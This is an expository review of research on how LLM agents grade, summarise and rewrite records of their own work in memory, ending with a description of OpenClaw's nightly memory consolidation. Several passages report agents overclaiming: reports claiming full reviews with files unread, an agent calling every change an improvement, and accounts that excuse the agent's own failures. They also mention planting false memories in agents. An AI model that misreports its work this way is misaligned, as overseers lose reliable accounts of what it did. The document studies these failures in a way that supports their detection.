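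Of the episodes that LUCID flagged, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. It missed many other wrong episodes, but it can help without finding every error. If demoting a wrong episode brings a gain g and demoting a good one causes a loss h, flagging helps on average when the share of flagged episodes that are wrong exceeds h / (g + h). If h is three times g, that share has to be above 75%.

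The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The agents with memory went through the questions in two different orders.

| Memory | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded, corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still beat having no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, even though 42% of the episodes it marked as correct were wrong. Inflated grades therefore reduced the benefit of memory here but did not eliminate it. LUCID's further gain was statistically significant in both orders. The BIRD experiment did not include a version that demoted the same number of episodes at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on demoting the right ones. On the factual questions, random demotion made the grades worse.

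#### Do the errors compound?

Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that errors grow as the agent reuses them. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the episodes it retrieved was a mistake marked as correct, and 61% when all of them were. From these figures and the grader's error rates, their model of the loop predicts that 45% of trusted episodes end up wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The observed figure was 42%.

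This match is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, and the grader accepted 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. At those rates, 43% of the memoryless agent's accepted answers would have been wrong, even without feedback from memory. The 32% error rate may be low because questions that retrieve clean episodes tend to come from easier databases. Bad memories were still linked to errors within each level of difficulty, so memory probably does some harm, but the experiment does not establish that the harm accumulates.

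An outside signal also has to be reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot agent that built its own success detector and adjusted it on sixteen episodes. The detector then marked 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them had failed.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

Some agents work on an open-ended goal for weeks and decide after each cycle whether they have made progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small test of this. An agent edited a website to increase signups, and a simulator it couldn't access calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary users would sign up. The calculation used only the page's size, the length of its text, the number of signup steps and whether there was a clear button.

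Each run had six cycles. Changes that the evaluator accepted stayed on the site, and the software undid the rest. Each of the three kinds of evaluator was used in three runs, which started from an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted without any improvement | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
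| A stronger model that read the files and edits | 9 of 18 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer quotes and an extra form field, and signups fell to 91. The agent's record of this run listed six improvements.

The first row is weak evidence of how well models grade themselves. The software accepted any change if the agent had edited a file and given a reason, and an agent that has to increase signups will naturally give a reason to expect that its change will. The second row is more informative. The stronger model was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative edits can hurt signups. It still accepted 4 of the 10 changes that did not help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. The zero in the last row follows from the design, because the simulator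 both made the decisions and measured the results.

A second task had requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as exactly three signup steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were useless. The judge's trouble in the first task was therefore a lack of information, since it could verify that the agent had added a customer quote but not how users would respond to it.

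This was a pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on the simulator's rules, which are an imperfect measure of success. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted the change as an improvement, but the judge reasonably rejected it because it would let in unverified signups. Park and Choi began the work after seeing a similar loop on a real website. Over six weeks, that loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero, though there was no comparison group.

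### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

A wrong grade does more damage if the agent copies old episodes closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found such copying in three agents that use past episodes as worked examples. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but it also leads agents to repeat mistakes.

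Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows how often it succeeded under four rules for adding new episodes.

| Episodes added | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

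Adding every episode to memory was worse than adding none, though only slightly for network attacks. Adding only the episodes a model approved nearly doubled accuracy on patient records, but it made the driving agent worse than having only its original examples. Those examples came from recorded driving, so they were probably better to copy than the agent's own predictions. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved episodes with correct ones. This improved its performance, and the improvement grew during the run when the agent stored every episode or only those a model approved.

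They also tried deleting episodes that had repeatedly led to poor results. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the software judged the results against correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. A deployed agent that labels its own failures lacks the reliable labels that Reddy's retention rule used.

### When self-judged memory helps

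*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains from memory even when the model has no access to correct answers. After each task, the model that performed it judges whether it succeeded, then writes up to three short lessons about what worked or, after a failure, what to avoid. For a new task, the software retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier task. The benchmarks were WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix.

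| Benchmark and model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

On WebArena's shopping tasks, keeping lessons from successes alone raised an agent's success rate from 39.0% to 46.5%, and keeping lessons from failures as well raised it to 49.7%.

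The judge's verdicts on these shopping tasks were right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the judge with simulated ones that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and the results hardly changed. But the simulated judges erred at random. A real judge is more likely to accept wrong results that look right, and it may make the same mistake on every similar task. Memory can therefore work well despite many random errors and still be degraded by the shared errors that cause the Echo Gap.

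The gains may also depend on the agent and the order of its tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated the WebArena test three times with a stronger baseline agent and gave the memory system the true outcomes instead of a model's judgement. ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they shuffled the tasks, the agent with memory did 4.5 percentage points worse than the agent without it. In the usual order, easy tasks come first, so the store starts with sound lessons.

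An agent can grade its answer correctly and still learn a bad method. In the shuffling study, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated travel distances with a formula for the shortest line across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent stored the method as a success and used it more and more, especially in runs where it was stored early. Deleting such a lesson may not be enough, because the episodes it influenced can produce the same lesson again (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026, *More Memory, Worse Agents*). Agents can also introduce errors when they write lessons. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) observed several models turning one unlucky failure into advice against the better tool.

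Self-judged memory is therefore most likely to help an agent that still has much to learn, on tasks where a result that looks right usually is right. Database queries only partly meet the second condition, because a query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. An agent with a good test suite can judge its results more reliably, provided it runs the tests before it grades the episode.

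### Favourable errors without a motive

The experiments show only that models make errors in favour of their own work. A model that approves 76% of its own wrong queries need not be self-serving like the people Greenwald described. A simpler explanation is that it judges results by how plausible they look, so it would approve plausible mistakes whoever made them.

Several results fit this explanation better than they fit self-interest. The GPT-5.4 models had no stake in Claude's answers, but their errors still resembled Claude's. The BIRD grader also accepted 90% of right answers, so it was lenient towards nearly everything. In the signup test, the stronger model both rejected real improvements and accepted harmful changes, but it made neither mistake once it could see the requirements.

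Models may favour their own work as well. Park and Choi cite research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the better a model recognises its own text, the more it prefers that text. Researchers could test for this in memory by showing a grader the same episode twice, labelled once as its own and once as another agent's, as Sedikides and Green compared memories about oneself with memories about another person, Chris. None of the memory experiments made that comparison. A difference between the two grades would still not prove a motive, because a model could have learned from human writing that people tend to describe their own work generously.

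The two explanations call for different remedies. If a grader favours its own work, a designer can hide who produced the episode. Hiding this would not help the coding agent notice that customers were missing from its restored table, because any grader would have to compare the table with another record of the day's signups.

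## Experiments on the lessons and summaries agents write

Many agents store a grade for each task along with a written account of it, such as a reflection on what went wrong, a lesson for next time or a summary that they revise as they work. An account can be wrong in more ways than a grade, which can only be too high or too low. The table illustrates four faults with an invented example.

| Fault | What happened | What the agent writes |
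|---|---|---|
| Omitting a failure | It deleted the customer table and then restored it | "Restored the customer table from a backup" |
| Blaming circumstances | It never checked which database it was connected to | "The databases have confusing names" |
| Learning from luck | A backup tool that nearly always works failed once | "Use the other backup tool", which fails more often |
| Inventing a cause or event | It deleted the table while clearing test data | "Deleted the table while renaming a column" |

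Omitting a failure or blaming it on circumstances makes the agent look better. Drawing a lesson from an outcome that was due to luck can make a good decision look like a mistake, and an invented event may not make anyone look better.

### Lessons from a chance failure

An agent can choose the right tool and still fail. In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether the lesson an agent writes after such a failure leads it to choose a worse tool next time.

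The experiment used 256 invented routine tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

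To separate decisions from outcomes, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run, in which either the better or the worse tool either succeeded or failed. The failures were temporary errors that revealed nothing about the tool. The test then had three steps:

1. A model read one version and wrote a lesson, following the instructions from ReasoningBank, which differ for successes and failures.
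2. A new session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one note. The note was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact.
3. The new session named the tool it would use first in the next run.

Let W be the percentage of answers that named the worse tool after a run with the better one. The effect of the lessons is

[W(failure, lesson) − W(success, lesson)] − [W(failure, irrelevant) − W(success, irrelevant)]

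Across eleven models and 90,084 answers, the result was (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect of the news of a failure alone.

The lesson from a failure had almost no effect (0.2%) when the new session learned that the previous run had succeeded, so it worked only together with news of a failure. Part of the effect may come from telling the session about the failure twice, because no version of the note repeated the failure without also giving advice.

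Choosing the worse tool was not always a clear error. The effect was 18.1 points in the half of the tasks where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, and 4.2 points in the half where the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another.

In the printed examples that led to a worse choice, the lesson sensibly advised switching tools after an error within the same run, but the new session applied this advice to its first choice in the next run. Other lessons avoided this problem, such as one in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

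Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences instructing the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The second used the same instructions after successes as after failures, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

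| Model | Original lesson | Judge the decision | Same instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

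Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this situation, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so in 5% and 3% of cases. Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral. They may also have a drawback, since a model allowed to write "no change needed" might ignore a tool that has really broken. The experiment could not detect this because none of its failures were signs of a broken tool.

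After a lucky success of the worse tool, the lessons made almost no difference. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The models treated bad luck as a mistake but did not treat good luck as skill, which is nearly the opposite of Greenwald's "beneffectance". This is probably because, under ReasoningBank's instructions for failures, the model must explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a lucky success, it was still plain from the log that the other tool was better.

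### Reflections on the wrong task

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for invented content in old logs of Reflexion, an agent that writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. They call such content confabulation, the psychological term for a false memory that the person sincerely believes.

The logs covered 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 attempts at each by gpt-3.5-turbo. The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections nearly copied earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

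It is surprising that none of the 121 reflections named the correct object. The researchers took the correct object from the name of each task's folder, so a mismatch between the folders and the logs would have produced the same result. The model is also very old. When the researchers repeated the 16 tasks with the newer gpt-4o-mini, all 142 of its reflections named the correct object, though about half still repeated earlier reflections.

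To test whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again without memory. The agent solved two tasks at the first attempt, where the old logs showed seven and eight attempts, and did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The paper gives conflicting figures for the agent with memory. It reports that these 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, but its comparison of remedies counts none as solved within ten. The best evidence that false reflections held the agent back therefore comes from only the two tasks it solved at the first attempt without memory.

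The proposed remedy is to give the model the facts instead of asking it to diagnose itself. A program searches the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and adds them to the prompt along with the original task. This raised the share of reflections naming the right object from 0% to 86% and reduced the share of near-copies from 64% to 10%. The first gain is partly due to the new prompt's wording, which included the task and told the model to name the exact objects. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any memory.

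Evidence from other tasks supports the idea behind the remedy. On coding problems, where a failed test shows what went wrong, reflections became repetitive on 17% of the problems that needed them. The figure was 32% for the household tasks and 82% for shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The tasks also differ in other ways, but software for the coding agent could easily copy the database address and the exact command into the entry about the deleted table, so the agent would have less to guess.

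### Explaining one's own failures and other agents'

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the claimed tendency of people to blame their own failures on the situation and other people's failures on their character. For example, someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who was waiting suspects laziness.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether models do the same. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failures that each had two plausible causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up the code" deletes unused functions, and either the vague request or the agent's failure to ask could be at fault. Half of the accounts involved a user and an assistant, and the other half an agent that plans work and another that carries it out. Each model read every account twice, once as the agent that had done the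 work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work, and each time had to blame either the agent or its circumstances.

The table shows how often the models blamed circumstances, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | User's assistant: own work | User's assistant: another's work | Agent pair: own work | Agent pair: another's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
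| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 4% | 63% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 8% | 68% | 47% |

Every model made more excuses for work that it believed was its own. This is some of the most direct evidence that agents explain their own failures more kindly than others'. But the models were hardly lenient when the other party was a user, and GPT-5.1 blamed itself 95% of the time even when it believed the work was its own. The failures were also not actually the models' own. Each had two plausible causes, so the test cannot show which judgement was wrong.

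Part of the difference may arise because a reviewer is supposed to find faults. Comparing these results with results for accounts that name no author would settle this. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) makes such a comparison for actions instead of explanations, and finds that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they attribute it to themselves.

To reduce the asymmetry, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to give the explanation of a failure that its role suggests, check it against the evidence, and then decide on a cause. They used questions about financial reports and databases for which the cause of each failure was known. They attributed a failure to circumstances if an earlier search had not supplied the necessary evidence, and otherwise to the agent that answered.

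| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right cause, finance | Excused self but blamed other, finance | Right cause, databases | Excused self but blamed other, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three steps in the prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Three steps, trained | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The bias in the first row is probably larger than the model's natural bias, because the prompt asked it to play a defensive agent and a critical reviewer. The gain in accuracy is more useful, since a model that spreads blame evenly between itself and others can still be wrong about the cause. The trained version identified the cause correctly more often.

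### Errors that survive rewriting

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after each step from the old summary and the latest observation. If the coding agent's summary wrongly includes "backup completed", the next version is likely to include it too, unless something prompts the agent to check. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call this persistence of incorrect claims through later updates "self-consistency bias".

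In their example, a single episode, an agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. In the next summary, the agent corrected the room but still wrote that the pot contained the substance. In later updates, the wrong room came back, while the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared without ever being corrected. The researchers picked this episode after the fact, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

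Choi and colleagues also compared ways of training a small model to write better summaries. In one, they trained it to predict a reward label, so that its internal representation would retain facts about progress. This raised its score on new tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation, from 45.2 to 49.0. Penalising the model when altered versions of the old summary changed its internal representation too much raised the score to 48.6. Training it to match the meaning of reference summaries lowered the score to 40.9. The researchers did not measure whether any of these methods made false claims disappear sooner, and a model could score higher for other reasons.

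Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, provide stronger evidence of damage from rewriting. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples, without memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same 19, so the experience it learned from contained no mistakes. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of updates. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds.

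To find out what causes the damage, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could change its memory.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original episodes | 76.6% |

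The model seems to do more harm by basing new lessons on faulty old ones than by editing the old ones, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons from the model gained another 20. The model loses the remaining 6.6 points when it first turns episodes into lessons.

Zhang and colleagues found that models merge lessons from different kinds of tasks and drop the conditions under which each applies. "Check the connection before deleting from a database that has a live copy" might become "check before deleting", which leaves out what the coding agent should check. In one memory store for shopping tasks, one bad procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing it improved the results.

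Stronger models have the same problem, but later. Four of them, given full control over their memory, all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the test puzzles without memory, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then 48%, so it still did better with memory than without. Some of the decline may be chance, since scores after the highest point in any series are lower.

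The remedy is to keep the original episodes and write lessons only occasionally. Agents that could choose mostly kept the originals, and they solved more puzzles than agents that had to turn every episode into a lesson. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a plain search of the original conversation did better than rewritten memories. In an autobiographical record, keeping the episodes also lets anyone check a doubtful lesson against the episode behind it.

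These errors, such as an unknown substance in a pot or a missing condition in a lesson, make the record worse, but none of them makes the agent look better. Rewriting could preserve a flattering error just as well, and the favourable description of the agent would then influence every later summary.

### Forgetting what conflicts with a declared identity

*New Paper*, a blog post from ClawSouls, a company that develops identity files for agents, proposes scoring each of an agent's memories by how well it fits a fixed description of who the agent is. Memories that support this identity stay, neutral ones fade at the normal rate, and conflicting ones fade faster. Fading lowers a memory's rank at retrieval but does not delete it.

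ClawSouls argues that an agent's identity should be "declared, not learned", mainly to keep it stable. Suppose a financial adviser agent must always disclose conflicts of interest, but users persuade it to skip the disclosure a few times. Those episodes enter its memory. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat what they retrieve, so each lapse could make the next more likely. An attacker could also plant false episodes to change the agent's behaviour.

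Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, gives a related argument for keeping an agent's values and personality in one file and its memories in another, so that if one is lost or damaged, the other remains. Menon compares this to the case of Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who could form no new memories but kept his skills and emotional responses. This argument supports a separate identity file but not the faster fading, because keeping such a file does not require the agent to forget anything.

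The objection to making conflicting memories fade faster is that this would suppress evidence against descriptions in the identity file. Breaking a rule such as "Always disclose conflicts of interest" doesn't make the rule wrong, but if the file describes the agent as "Careful with live data", the deleted table is evidence against that description.

Suppose the coding agent has ten clean database changes and one accident in its record. The clean changes lose half their weight every 180 days, and the accident loses half its weight every 30 days. After 180 days, each clean change has a weight of 0.5 and the accident has a weight of 1/64. The accident is one of eleven episodes, or 9%, but has 0.3% of the total weight. These rates are invented, but the accident's share shrinks whenever it fades faster than the clean changes. The rule favours whatever the profile contains, flattering or not, but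 people who write profiles for their products have little reason to make them unflattering.

Faster fading is also a doubtful defence against manipulation, because it depends on what a memory contains and not on who wrote it. An attacker could word a false memory to fit the agent's profile, and the rule would then preserve it. Checking provenance addresses this more directly, since the software can treat entries from unknown sources as untrusted whether or not they fit the profile.

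In *Selective Rigidity*, Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu define a better goal, resisting pressure against the declared identity while still accepting corrections compatible with it. They prove that a gate that uses only the agent's current behaviour can score no more than about 0.25 on their measure. To score higher, a system needs other information, such as the history of the behaviour. Faster fading would make part of that history harder to retrieve. Their goal also does not cover a true report that contradicts the description, such as the one about the deleted table.

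No published test of the fading rule appears to exist. The ClawSouls post announces a preprint, *The Forgetting Problem*, on the research repository Zenodo. It only describes a plan for an experiment with and without the identity file and with and without faster fading. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BMAM*, report results for the closest system, which they built to protect memories relevant to identity. However, they define identity preservation as keeping the user's preferences and traits. Their "identity-integrity" score of 87.5% measures how well the system recovered after they exported, erased and restored its memory, so it does not show whether conflicting memories should fade.

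### Biased or self-serving?

To show that an agent's record is self-serving, researchers would have to find that it favours the agent when compared with the full log, and that it does so more than an account of another agent's work favours that other agent. Several studies have made the first comparison, using the reports that agents give to users.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs in 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of the omissions are ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when a person had to correct the agent during the session, so there is little sign that agents were hiding their failures.

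In other experiments, agents more clearly overstated how well they had done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews that required them to read every file. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. In Park and Choi's signup test, the agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, though signups failed to rise in 56% of them.

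These reports are too favourable, but that alone does not show why. *MCAIR* (2026) treats false claims of completion as mismatches with the log, not as evidence of intentional deception. An agent may instead have described what it planned to do, or lost track of a file it skipped. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what the agent saw or changed even when the task succeeded.

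The evidence for "self-serving" in the stricter sense comes from the experiments that changed only who had supposedly done the work. They suggest that models modestly favor actions attributed to them when judging and explaining those actions. None of them tested whether this preference affects what agents store in memory, and the lessons written after chance failures were biased against the agent's good decisions.

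None of these studies compares a memory store that an agent has kept and rewritten for months with the complete log of the same period. Researchers could do this by marking every success and failure in the log and counting how many of each the agent can still retrieve. They would then give a second copy of the agent the same log, labelled as another agent's work, and let it write its own summaries. If failures disappear faster than successes under both labels, the record is too favourable because of how agents summarise. If this happens only when the work is labelled as the agent's own, the bias is self-serving.

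## Deployed systems and reports of their use

Some deployed agents keep and rewrite a record of their work for months. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to chat, email and other tools. Its documentation specifies the rule it uses to choose memories, including the individual weights.

### OpenClaw's memory files

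OpenClaw keeps an agent's memories in plain text files that the owner can open and edit. Its *Memory overview* describes four kinds of file. The agent writes observations and session summaries into daily notes, one file per date. MEMORY.md is the long-term memory and holds lasting facts, decisions and short summaries. USER.md holds the user's preferences, and DREAMS.md is a diary that records what the nightly selection did, for people to read.

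The software loads MEMORY.md and USER.md at the start of every session, but the agent has to search for most daily notes. If MEMORY.md exceeds its size limit, the full file stays on disk but the agent sees only a shortened copy, so it may never read some of the entries in its long-term memory.

The agent makes the first selection when it decides what to put in a daily note. Before the software summarises a long conversation to free up the context window, it prompts the agent to save anything important. An owner can also ask the agent to remember something.

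In OpenClaw, separate files hold the agent's personality and operating instructions, and the model receives them on every turn. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can rewrite these files too, so an identity file may not be the fixed description that ClawSouls intends.

### A night of "dreaming"

Every night at 3 a.m., unless the owner changes the schedule, OpenClaw runs a consolidation process called dreaming. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* divides it into three phases:

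1. The light phase collects recent daily notes, records of past searches and conversation transcripts. It removes duplicates and sets aside candidates for long-term memory.
2. The REM phase looks for recurring themes and notes which candidates belong to them.
3. The deep phase scores the candidates and rejects those below certain thresholds. A language model then decides whether to add each remaining one to MEMORY.md, merge it with an existing entry or let it replace one.

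The score is a weighted sum of six signals. The values in this example are invented.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the entry matched the searches that returned it | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Frequency | How often it has come up | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity | How many different searches returned it | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
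| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Recurrence | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Conceptual richness | How densely it is packed with concept tags | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.767 |

A candidate that came up in the first two phases also gets a small bonus, which the example leaves out. According to OpenClaw's *Memory*, a candidate needs a score of at least 0.75, three recalls and three distinct queries. The example narrowly meets the score threshold, so it passes if it also meets the other two conditions. If its query diversity were 0.4, it would score 0.737 and fail. Recency halves every 14 days, so a value of 0.9 means the entry is about two days old. At two weeks, with everything else unchanged, it would score 0.707 and fail.

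An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Memory* set the minimum score at 0.8. The example fails at that threshold. It would need a query diversity of at least 0.82 to pass, and with the maximum of 1.0 it would score 0.827. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* used a still simpler rule, which gave frequency and relevance a weight of 0.35 each and query diversity and recency 0.15 each. Under that rule the example scores 0.82 and clears the nightly minimum of 0.75. The same memory would therefore have passed at first, failed under the later rule, and would pass now. The documentation gives no experimental basis for the weights or thresholds, so it is hard to say which result is right.

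The new default setting probably matters more than the new threshold. Owners had to switch dreaming on in both earlier versions, but it now runs unless they switch it off.

### What the rule favours

The six signals mostly measure how much an entry has already come up, and none measures emotion, surprise or harm. Past use is a sensible guide to ordinary needs, since Anderson and Schooler found that people are more likely to need what they have needed often and recently, but it is a poor guide to events like the coding agent's accident. Suppose the agent deletes the live customer table on Monday and spends the next month on sales reports. It searches for the report format with several different queries, and the note on it enters MEMORY.md. No search returns the accident, so it has no distinct queries and fails the test, however serious it was.

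The accident stays in Monday's daily note, where a search can still find it, but the agent has to think of searching. OpenClaw attaches trigger phrases to some long-term entries, so that a message on the same subject automatically brings them into the prompt, but it never does this for daily notes. A warning about the live database is most useful to an agent that doesn't know it needs one, which is also the agent least likely to search for it. An owner who is upset about the accident can solve the problem by telling the agent to remember it, so human emotion may still influence what OpenClaw keeps.

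OpenClaw's argument for the rule is that a memory should be kept because it has proved useful, rather than because it sounded confident when the agent wrote it. This is an advantage over self-grades, because an agent cannot promote an episode just by calling it a success. But an entry returned by a search counts as recalled even if it is false or the agent ignores it. A false entry that keeps matching common questions will score well, and repeated use can amplify its errors, as it does in stores that rely on self-grades.

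OpenClaw prevents one kind of loop by marking text that came from memory, so that the agent doesn't save it again as something new ("A fact recalled one hundred times stays one fact"). Repeated recall still raises the fact's rank.

OpenClaw takes candidates for long-term memory only from conversations with a person, which excludes scheduled jobs, routine check-ins and the work of helper agents. Its stated reason is that audits of always-on agents, which it does not name, found that the great majority of automatically captured memories were noise. The exclusion probably does remove a lot of clutter, but it also means that an accident during a scheduled job at night is not eligible unless the agent and its owner talk about it later. This is an odd gap in an autobiographical record, since nobody else was watching when the agent worked alone.

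### Safeguards in the nightly rewrite

Before the ranking starts, OpenClaw sorts every piece of text by origin: the owner, the agent, an untrusted source such as a web page or a stranger in a group chat, or the system's own routine prompts. Untrusted and system text cannot enter MEMORY.md, whatever its score, though the agent can still find untrusted text by searching. Text planted in a memory store can influence an agent for a long time, and the OpenClaw project acknowledges that these checks do not stop every such attack.

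The checks also don't catch the agent's own mistakes. If the coding agent writes that it completely restored the customer table when a day's customers are missing, the sentence remains eligible because it comes from a trusted source. Zahn and Chana's gate had the same weakness when reputable sources were wrong.

Three further safeguards limit the damage a rewrite can do. First, the model only decides what to add or merge, and the software builds the new entries from the original notes, each with a reference to the file and lines it came from. This should avoid much of the harm that Zhang and colleagues found when models kept rewriting their own lessons. But the software keeps at most about 160 tokens of each note, perhaps 120 words. A long account of the accident could lose the part about who had configured the connection, although the line reference shows where to look for it.

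The software also rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries. Because the limit applies to each rewrite separately, it slows a steady loss but doesn't prevent it. In an extreme case, a file with 100 entries that lost a quarter of its remaining entries every night would have 32 left after four nights and 13 after a week, though someone reading the nightly summaries in DREAMS.md would probably notice. The software saves the previous version of MEMORY.md before changing it. If the model is unavailable or its decisions fail the checks, the software goes back to adding the new entries at the end.

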